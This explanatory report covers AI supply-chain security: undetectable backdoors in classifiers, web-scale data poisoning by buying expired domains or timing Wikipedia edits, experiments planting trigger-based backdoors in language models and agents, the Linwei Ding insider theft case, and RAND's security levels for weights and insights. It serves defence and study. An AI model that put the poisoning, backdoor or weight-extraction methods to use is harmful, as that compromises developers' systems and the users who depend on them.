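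Fuzzing is a common dynamic test in which a tester sends a server many malformed inputs and watches for crashes. It suits faults like the memory corruption in PyTorch's loader, but it could easily miss the pickle flaw, because random bytes seldom form a valid pickle and the server would only report an error. A tester who suspected the flaw could send a valid pickle with a harmless, visible effect and see whether that effect occurred. A simpler check is to try every open connection from another machine without logging in. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. An exposed connection does not prove that the software behind it unpickles messages, however.

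### Backdoors that neither method can see

A model can pass all these tests and still have a backdoor in its weights. The static scanner finds no forbidden function, because the file may contain only numbers. The dynamic test finds nothing unusual, because the backdoor runs as part of the model's ordinary computation. Attackers can create such a backdoor by altering the training data, and a dishonest trainer can also do it in other ways.

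Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrusted outsider to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. In their first construction, which works on any model, the trainer adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. If the input contains one, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Making a valid signature requires the trainer's secret key, so if forging one would take infeasibly long, a customer who can only send inputs and read answers has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. A customer who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures.

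The second construction withstands that kind of inspection, even by someone with the complete architecture, weights and training data. It applies to certain methods that transform each input using random numbers and then learn from the result. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, but picks the random numbers in a way that plants a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any feasible computation, nobody can tell these numbers from ones picked honestly.

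The paper concludes that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". No feasible test can therefore work on every model, although a cruder backdoor may leave traces that a test can find. The second construction covers only particular learning methods, so it doesn't establish the same result for a large language model trained in the usual way. But a customer with good reason to distrust a trainer can't rule out a backdoor by testing the finished model, and the trainer's signature on the file would not help.

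Training the model further may not remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make the signature-based kind survive it. The customer can instead check how the trainer produced the model. In the second construction, the trainer can choose only the random numbers. Gensyn's replayable training run computed its random numbers from a seed and a position, so an auditor can confirm them by repeating a step. This check works against a dishonest trainer only if someone else chooses the seed.

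## Tampering with training data: two experiments

Language models learn largely from the public web, so someone with no access to a lab can try to plant a backdoor in its models by altering pages the lab will later collect. Unlike the intruders at Mercor, who reportedly copied training data, this attacker adds to it. Developers can't reliably find a backdoor by examining a trained model's weights, so most of the defence has to happen before training.

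In 2023 researchers worked out how an outsider could get altered material into well-known datasets and what it would cost. In October 2025 another group measured how much altered material it takes to change a model's behaviour.

### Buying the addresses that a dataset points to

Many large image datasets contain web addresses rather than images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from whoever runs those sites at the time. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but a user may receive something different from what the dataset's makers saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

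The easiest way to carry it out is to buy expired domain names. A site's owner only leases its name, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and serve new content at the old addresses. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which ones were for sale. Some of their results:

| Dataset | Released | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
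|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

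To test whether such a small share could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who buys a domain can't edit the captions in the dataset's list. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, also with 1,000 images, they made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

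They also bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each one with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The study is strong evidence that an attacker could have poisoned these datasets, but when they searched for signs that somebody had already done so, they found only a domain speculator who was serving advertisements in place of the original pictures.

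### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably not appear in a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can time an edit to make it more likely to be included.

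English Wikipedia took its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the start time. The snapshot software worked through the articles in order of ID number, at a steady speed, over nearly a day. The researchers could usually use the timing of the previous snapshot to predict when the software would reach a given article to within about half an hour. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before the software reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after a volunteer removed it from the site.

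The researchers estimated that this attack, which they call frontrunning, could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison. They based these figures on the editing history and made no edits themselves. They acknowledge that bans and limits on editing speed would probably stop anyone from altering so many pages. Altering only a few hundred articles would be much easier.

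Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a cryptographic hash of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check these hashes in img2dataset, the download tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted a fix. They had suggested visiting articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from an edit at a random time, and holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include volunteers' later corrections.

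Hash checks discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, and a strict check rejects those images along with any poisoned ones. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more data, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it. The loss of data may be one reason why three datasets published after the researchers' warning still came without hashes.

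### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Until 2025, researchers mostly described poison as a percentage, which made larger models look safer because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. The research team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

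They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual number of tokens. For each of these eight setups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

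The team planted a harmless behaviour. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

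The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, the old figure, would have taken about 600 times as much text.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution from extra clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean data also made little difference when the team held the model's size fixed. They found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the German-switch attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo to succeed more than 80% of the time,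 whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 other examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a separate study of fine-tuning, also notes that a small number of poisoned samples often determines whether an attack works.

These results don't show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial model. Thirteen billion weights is small by current standards, and writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes both points and concludes that the result doesn't prove a 250-document attack could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. The experimenters also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. A real attacker's pages would first have to get past the lab's filters, and random tokens are easy to filter out.

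### Harder behaviour and later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted a more dangerous attack, a backdoor meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's program on the user's machine. They trained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer.

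When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could already exist on the target's machines, the largest agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in other text, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never gave the command, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned agents on tests of ability, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning.

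Smaller doses had much less effect. In a single run with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model gave the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 documents that had worked every time in the gibberish experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every behaviour. The 0.1% dose came to roughly 500,000 documents. Planting that many would be difficult but perhaps not impossible, since $1,000 would once have bought a similar share of COYO-700M.

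The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether later training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German switch from their 6.9-billion-weight model by training it to answer German questions in English. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor that disabled a model's refusals. But in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, preference training on the same collection of harmlessness examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%.

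A plausible explanation is that later training works best when it happens to oppose the planted behaviour. The German questions taught the exact opposite of the backdoor, and harmlessness examples teach a model to refuse. Neither teaches a model much about which commands an agent should run. This can't fully explain the results, because Souly and colleagues also found that 100,000 harmless fine-tuning examples eventually removed a backdoor against refusals. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't be sure that the usual training will remove it.

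### Change control for data

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published joint guidance on protecting AI data with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that use AI, but much of it applies to labs that train models.

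The basic step is to freeze the data by copying it into storage where nobody can overwrite a file. Any later cleaning produces a new version beside the old one. As in model signing, the lab then hashes every file and lists the hashes. It also hashes the list, which gives one short string that identifies the whole dataset.

If the code repository stores this string instead of a path, and the training job rejects any data that doesn't match it, changing the training data requires an approved pull request. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) also recommends signatures. The organisation signs a dataset when it receives it, each person who revises the data signs the revision, and an append-only ledger records the history. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the guidance says to abort the run and audit the database for changes. Import jobs should not have access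 to the keys used to sign the data, just as training code should not have access to the keys used to sign a model.

New sources need approval as well. A useful request would state who runs the site, who can edit it, and when and with which program the lab collected the data. A second person would review the request. Under the guidance, publishers of lists of web addresses should supply hashes, and downloaders should discard any content that doesn't match. For snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, developers should use only those that a trusted party has verified.

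General web crawls are harder to check because there is no trusted original to compare them with. The guidance suggests trusting an item, such as an image and its caption, only if it appears on many sites. This makes poisoning more expensive, but the method is difficult to apply to text for a language model, since a useful page is often the only copy of its content. The guidance advises organisations not to use crawled data yet if they can't do the necessary checks, and describes filtering poison out of web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor".

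Later research undercuts its advice that developers add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples and make the model "forget" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that even a fourfold increase in clean data made little difference to models of the same size. Extra data may help against other kinds of poisoning, but a lab shouldn't count on it to weaken a backdoor.

### What hashes and random checks can find

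A hash stops split-view poisoning if the dataset's makers compute it when they first collect the page, but it doesn't stop an edit made just before a Wikipedia snapshot. Suppose a lab collects a web page on 1 March and records its hash. In June the site's domain expires, and an attacker buys it and replaces the text. When the lab downloads the page again in September, the hash doesn't match, so the lab discards the new version. But if the attacker had edited the page on 28 February, the lab would have hashed the poisoned text, and every later check would pass.

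Finding poison that was there from the start means looking at the contents. Take the 260 billion tokens of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. At about 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If reviewers read 100,000 documents chosen at random, the chance that they see at least one poisoned document is:

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9%

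At a minute per document, this would take one person about a year. To raise the chance to 95%, reviewers would have to read about 3.1 million documents, around 30 years' work. They would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with the documents Hu and colleagues used, many of which read like ordinary technical writing.

Random checks work far better on one source at a time. If all 250 poisoned documents are among the 10,000 supplied by a new source, a reviewer who reads 200 of that source's documents at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. This is a good reason to sample each source before approving it. An attacker can spread the poisoned documents across many sources, but then has to get into all of them.

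Automatic filters can check all the training data. False alarms are much less of a problem for them than for scanners of model files, because nobody has to investigate a rejected web page and a lab loses little by discarding 1% of the harmless ones. An imperfect filter seems more valuable than Hu and colleagues suggest. They argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, because an attack needs so little of it. But if 250 documents must get through and the filter removes 99% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 25,000. The rejected pages would then contain thousands of documents with the same odd pattern, so they are worth sampling too.

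### Tracing a model back to its data

If a lab learns that someone poisoned a data source, it needs to know which models trained on it. To trace this, the lab needs the dataset's hash, the version of the filtering code, the proportions in which it mixed its sources, and the order in which the training run read the documents. With these records, it can find the last checkpoint saved before the run reached the poisoned data and restart training from there.

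How much retraining this avoids depends on where the poisoned documents were in the run. If 250 of them are scattered at random, the first will on average appear after 1/251 of the data, or about 1 billion of 260 billion tokens. Restarting from before that point means repeating almost the whole run. If the poisoned documents came from a source used only in the final stage, the lab has to repeat only that stage.

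Training the existing model against the backdoor is cheaper, but investigators need to know the trigger and the planted behaviour. Good records help here too, because investigators can use them to find the poisoned documents, which show both. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the German switch but did not remove it. This training would also address only the backdoor that investigators had found.

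## Source code taken by an employee: the case against Linwei Ding

Unlike the attackers in most of the earlier cases, Linwei Ding worked inside the company whose files he took. As a software engineer at Google, he could open confidential documents about its AI data centres, and between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied more than a thousand files to a personal account. Google discovered this at the end of December 2023.

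Most of what Ding took was specifications and design documents, not source code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and include the chip's instruction sets and the design of the software that divides work among connected chips. Two cover machines and software for the graphics processors (GPUs) that Google buys from another company. The other two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly across large networks. Such documents could be more useful to an imitator than code, since the code may run only on hardware the imitator doesn't have.

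### Nineteen months from the first upload to its discovery

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding stole more than 500 files, and prosecutors doubled that number a year later. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial concerned 105 of those documents.

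Google had data loss prevention software, which monitors and logs certain transfers out of a company's network. Ding pasted material from the documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, this evaded the monitoring. The PDFs probably went undetected because they were new files, without the names, labels or fingerprints of the originals.

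The uploads began on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI clusters. He did not tell Google about either company.

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google did not yet know about the earlier uploads. Later that month, after signing the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

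Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads, the first of which he had made 587 days earlier. Investigators reviewed camera footage from the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China. Google had an automatic alert for an account that connects from one place while its owner's badge is in use at another, but the indictment doesn't mention whether it went off.

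### Were the documents secret?

A trade secret must be secret, be protected by reasonable measures, and have economic value because it is secret. At the opening of the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents failed all three tests (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). They said that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents, and that the value lay in the billions Google had spent building the systems.

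The defence's argument about how the documents were protected matters most for pipeline security. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), the defence told the jury that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice and that staff did not understand the labelling system. The indictment, by contrast, describes access limited to people whose jobs related to the subject. The defence also said that Ding never used, passed on or tried to sell anything. Prosecutors replied that he had uploaded more documents when investors wanted more technical detail, and that expert witnesses thought the documents would let him skip much of the design work.

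The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

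The espionage counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria acquitted him of these counts on 20 August. As MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) explains, the evidence suggested only that, by the last months of 2023, Ding intended to make money from the Chinese government. The uploads had ended by then. Prosecutors pointed to the December download, but Chhabria said they had never presented it to the jury as a separate theft.

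On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* reports that prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

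Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but the indictment describes an agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

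The theft verdicts mean that the jury found Google's measures reasonable for at least some documents in each category. Reasonable measures can fall well short of what would stop a thief. The requirement still gives labs a legal reason to label files and restrict access, because a company that does neither may have no trade secret to defend in court.

### Controls on people who are allowed in

An intruder usually does something that no legitimate user would, such as logging in with a stolen token or running a strange program on a build server. An insider can use their own password and work laptop to open files they are allowed to see, so investigators have to look at how much the person copied, when, and where the copies went.

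The number of uploads would have been a weak sign of theft in this case. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents over 346 days, fewer than four a day on average, and an engineer may read more than that on an ordinary morning. The destination was a better sign, since almost nobody needs to send chip specifications to a personal account. But Ding's account was on Google's own cloud service, so a rule that blocked outside addresses might have missed the uploads. The timing looks damning only in hindsight, because Google didn't know about the job offer or the investors while he was copying.

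Granting access by project limits what one person can take. Ding wrote software for GPUs, yet three of the seven categories concerned TPUs. If he had needed permission for each project's documents, someone would have had to approve his access to the TPU specifications and might have asked why he wanted it. The drawback is that researchers have to wait for approvals and miss ideas from other teams' designs. Granting temporary access immediately and reviewing it the next day would remove most of the delay, but reviewers would catch misuse a day late.

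Alerts on unusual copying slow people down only when they go off. If an alert wrongly flagged one employee in a thousand each week, 160,000 employees would generate 160 false alarms a week, each of which might mean questioning an innocent person. Limiting the alert to the 5,000 people closest to the most valuable designs would reduce that to five. Alerts also give staff a reason to read less, because someone reading widely before joining a new project can look just like someone preparing to leave. Alerts that cover transfers out of the company but not reading are less disruptive.

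Managed devices, meaning computers whose settings the company controls, offered limited protection. On his Google-issued laptop, Ding could still paste from a confidential document and upload the result. Showing the most sensitive documents only in a remote window that blocks copying would have stopped this method, although someone could still photograph the screen. It would also constantly disrupt engineers, who paste error messages, settings and bits of code all day. The restriction seems worthwhile for chip specifications and unreleased designs, but hard to justify for everything else.

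Checks at departure barely affect researchers who stay, and they were Google's clearest chance to do better. The company held the relevant records throughout. On 8 December it knew that Ding had sent files to a personal account, but it took his word that nothing remained. Searching the past two years' transfers that day would probably have exposed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, before he downloaded the files to his own computer. The same search could start automatically whenever someone resigns. Some companies also cut off access as soon as someone gives notice, but this makes it hard to hand over work and treats everyone who leaves as a suspect.

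Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria's August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The ruling's description should worry a lab more, because a careful thief would presumably have gone undetected for longer than 19 months.

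### Publishing the source by accident

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, an event it attributed to a packaging error. According to press reports, the code ran to about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files. At 50 lines to a page, that is about 10,000 pages, nearly as many as Ding moved in a year.

The controls on insiders don't help against this kind of leak, because the system that publishes a release has permission to send files out publicly. Ordinary release tests can also miss it, because they check that the program works, and extra files don't stop it from working. A signature or provenance record would still have been valid.

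A project can guard against this by listing the files that belong in a package and having the release job stop if it finds any others, or if the package is suddenly much larger than the last one. A release queue such as npm's staged publishing also lets a maintainer read the file list before anyone outside can download the package. These checks take researchers almost no effort. Withdrawing the package afterwards achieves little, since strangers may already have copies, as they do of the repositories that thieves took from Mistral.

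### Know-how and RAND's insight security levels

According to the prosecution, Ding needed files because he wanted more than his own knowledge could get him. A person can carry other valuable secrets in memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, studies how to protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems.

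Weights are easier to contain than documents or insights because they are large and sit in known files, so a lab can watch for big transfers and limit how fast data leaves. At 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 14,000 pages would take up 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 64 gigabytes for Marin's model. An insight can be even smaller. It might be a few lines of code, a setting on a screen or the knowledge that a certain method failed, and it is also recorded in documents, chat messages and experiment logs and remembered by everyone who worked on it. Network monitoring can't detect what employees say in person, and a lab can't delete what a former employee remembers.

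Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors in nine categories and propose five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it and is meant to counter a more capable class of attacker, much like RAND's earlier levels for model weights. The first two mostly extend ordinary company security and need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification, separate compartments for different insights, controls on insiders, divided networks and checks on suppliers. The fourth and fifth are meant to defend against highly capable states and could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Some of those measures might take years to put in place and need government help.

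If Ding's lawyers described Google's labelling correctly, these documents lacked the formal classification that the third level requires. Ding was an employee who worked alone and for himself. A state that recruited someone in his position could supply better methods and act more patiently.

The report's central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold a complete insight. The harm this does to research is easy to underestimate. In a lab of 500 researchers who can all talk freely, there are 124,750 possible pairs. Splitting the lab into ten compartments of 50 reduces what one disloyal researcher can reveal to about a tenth, but it also reduces the number of pairs who can talk freely to 12,250, about a tenth of the original number. Since new methods often come from combining two people's work, the compartments could harm a lab more than the leaks they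 prevent.

Open research makes the choice harder. Researchers publish to get credit, attract colleagues and let outsiders find their mistakes. Marin and the Allen Institute for AI release much of what the higher levels would restrict, so outsiders can examine their pipelines. Secrecy is also less useful if a rival is likely to discover the same method within a few months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights deserve protection.

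Confidential labels seem best reserved for a short list of methods that give a long lead or would make a dangerous capability much easier to build. Labeling everything would be simpler, but people who see the label every day would stop paying attention to it. Ding's lawyers described to the jury one document marked "Confidential" that was an image of a cartoon.

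## Protecting model weights: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Model weights are more useful to a thief than the documents Linwei Ding took from Google. A thief who steals a chip design still has to make the chip, but one who steals weights needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for judging how well a lab protects its weights from theft and copying. The levels don't cover tampering.

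### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Several appear in the cases above, such as exposed credentials, compromised dependencies and suppliers with access. Seven are physical, from planting a USB device to an armed break-in or a military takeover of the site. Five work through people, including bribery, extortion and training a candidate to get hired. The list also includes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's timing, power use, sound or radio emissions.

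The researchers generally included an attack only if they found evidence of its real-world use. They made exceptions for some newer attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and for a few state methods that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined each security level by the class it should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

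| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Basic encryption, access lists and logs, multifactor login, a yearly internal review |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of copies, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, approval by two people, elite outside red teams |
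| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few permitted suppliers |

SL3 covers the threat from an employee like Ding. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

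SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Multiple layers are needed because the most capable states have many zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed. If each layer stopped nine attacks in ten, two layers would let through one attack in 100 and eight would let through one in 100 million. This holds only if the layers fail independently, which they would not if one administrator could switch off all eight.

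### How RAND estimated what attackers can do

The researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists and six came from the wider security industry. The others were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. They scored the feasibility of each attack from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each class of attacker.

A score is roughly the chance that a single operation by the most capable attacker in that class would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps. If an attack is meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

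The researchers collected initial estimates, showed the experts draft scores and asked for corrections, then held workshops for the experts to argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred, not calculated averages. Seeing the draft scores may also have biased the experts' answers towards them.

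These scores helped decide the security level for each measure. A defence against an attack goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes of attacker and higher for states, so a lab worried only about criminals and disgruntled employees could skip defences against those eight.

The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about states, side-channel attacks and how many zero-days the best attackers have. For attacks specific to AI, they agreed mainly that nobody knew the answers. RAND thinks the estimates for states may be too low, because only some state operations become public and because states can easily reuse tools they have already built.

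Repeated attempts also matter. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success each time. An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A larger uncertainty is how much each defence helps. The scores describe attacks on a company with weak protection and don't measure how much harder the same attacks become at SL3 or SL4. The researchers assigned measures to levels through rounds of consultation, and RAND presents the result as a rough guide, not a standard to certify against. A lab that has implemented every SL3 measure follows informed recommendations, but nobody has shown by experiment that it can keep out a cybercrime syndicate.

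### Fewer copies, encryption and keys

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a lab has to protect every copy equally well. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to another server, as long as the lab tracks the copy and protects it to the same standard. At SL3, the lab keeps weights in a small number of central locations, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Keeping weights on laptops would fail SL2, but Thiergart, a leader of an industry effort to reach SL5, said in the talk *Security* (2025) that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

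RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption of stored weights at SL1 and 256-bit at SL2. Key length is rarely the weak point, since an attacker is more likely to look for a key the lab has left accessible than to try to break the encryption.

From SL2, a key management system therefore holds the keys, so they are never stored in a readable file. From SL3, the machines that hold the keys aren't used for any less secure work. The strongest arrangement uses a dedicated chip that performs cryptographic operations on request without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the surrounding computer can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but may still be able to get the chip to decrypt something. The chip therefore also needs rules on who can make requests and what they can request.

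### Confidential computing and its gaps

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running, when encryption at rest no longer helps. It uses hardware to isolate or encrypt a program's memory so that the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators, can't read it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly saw it as a strategic next step, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

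*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts this protection in the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. When the chip starts, it measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key built into it during manufacture. The owner of the weights checks this signed statement, called an attestation, before sending anything. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only after blocking the host computer's access to the relevant memory. It encrypts any output before restoring that access.

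Chips on sale don't yet do all of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, according to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so a flaw there could defeat both. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. This is a serious gap for a lab worried about attacks by states, because the weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip's computing cores, where someone with the right equipment might read them.

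An attacker may not need to break the isolation to steal the weights. In what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, a compromised host extracts them by combining permitted operations. Suppose the chip will multiply a table of weights by any list of numbers and return the answer. If the list is all zeros except for a single 1, the answer is one column of the table. Repeating this with the 1 in each position returns the whole table, though each request looks like ordinary arithmetic.

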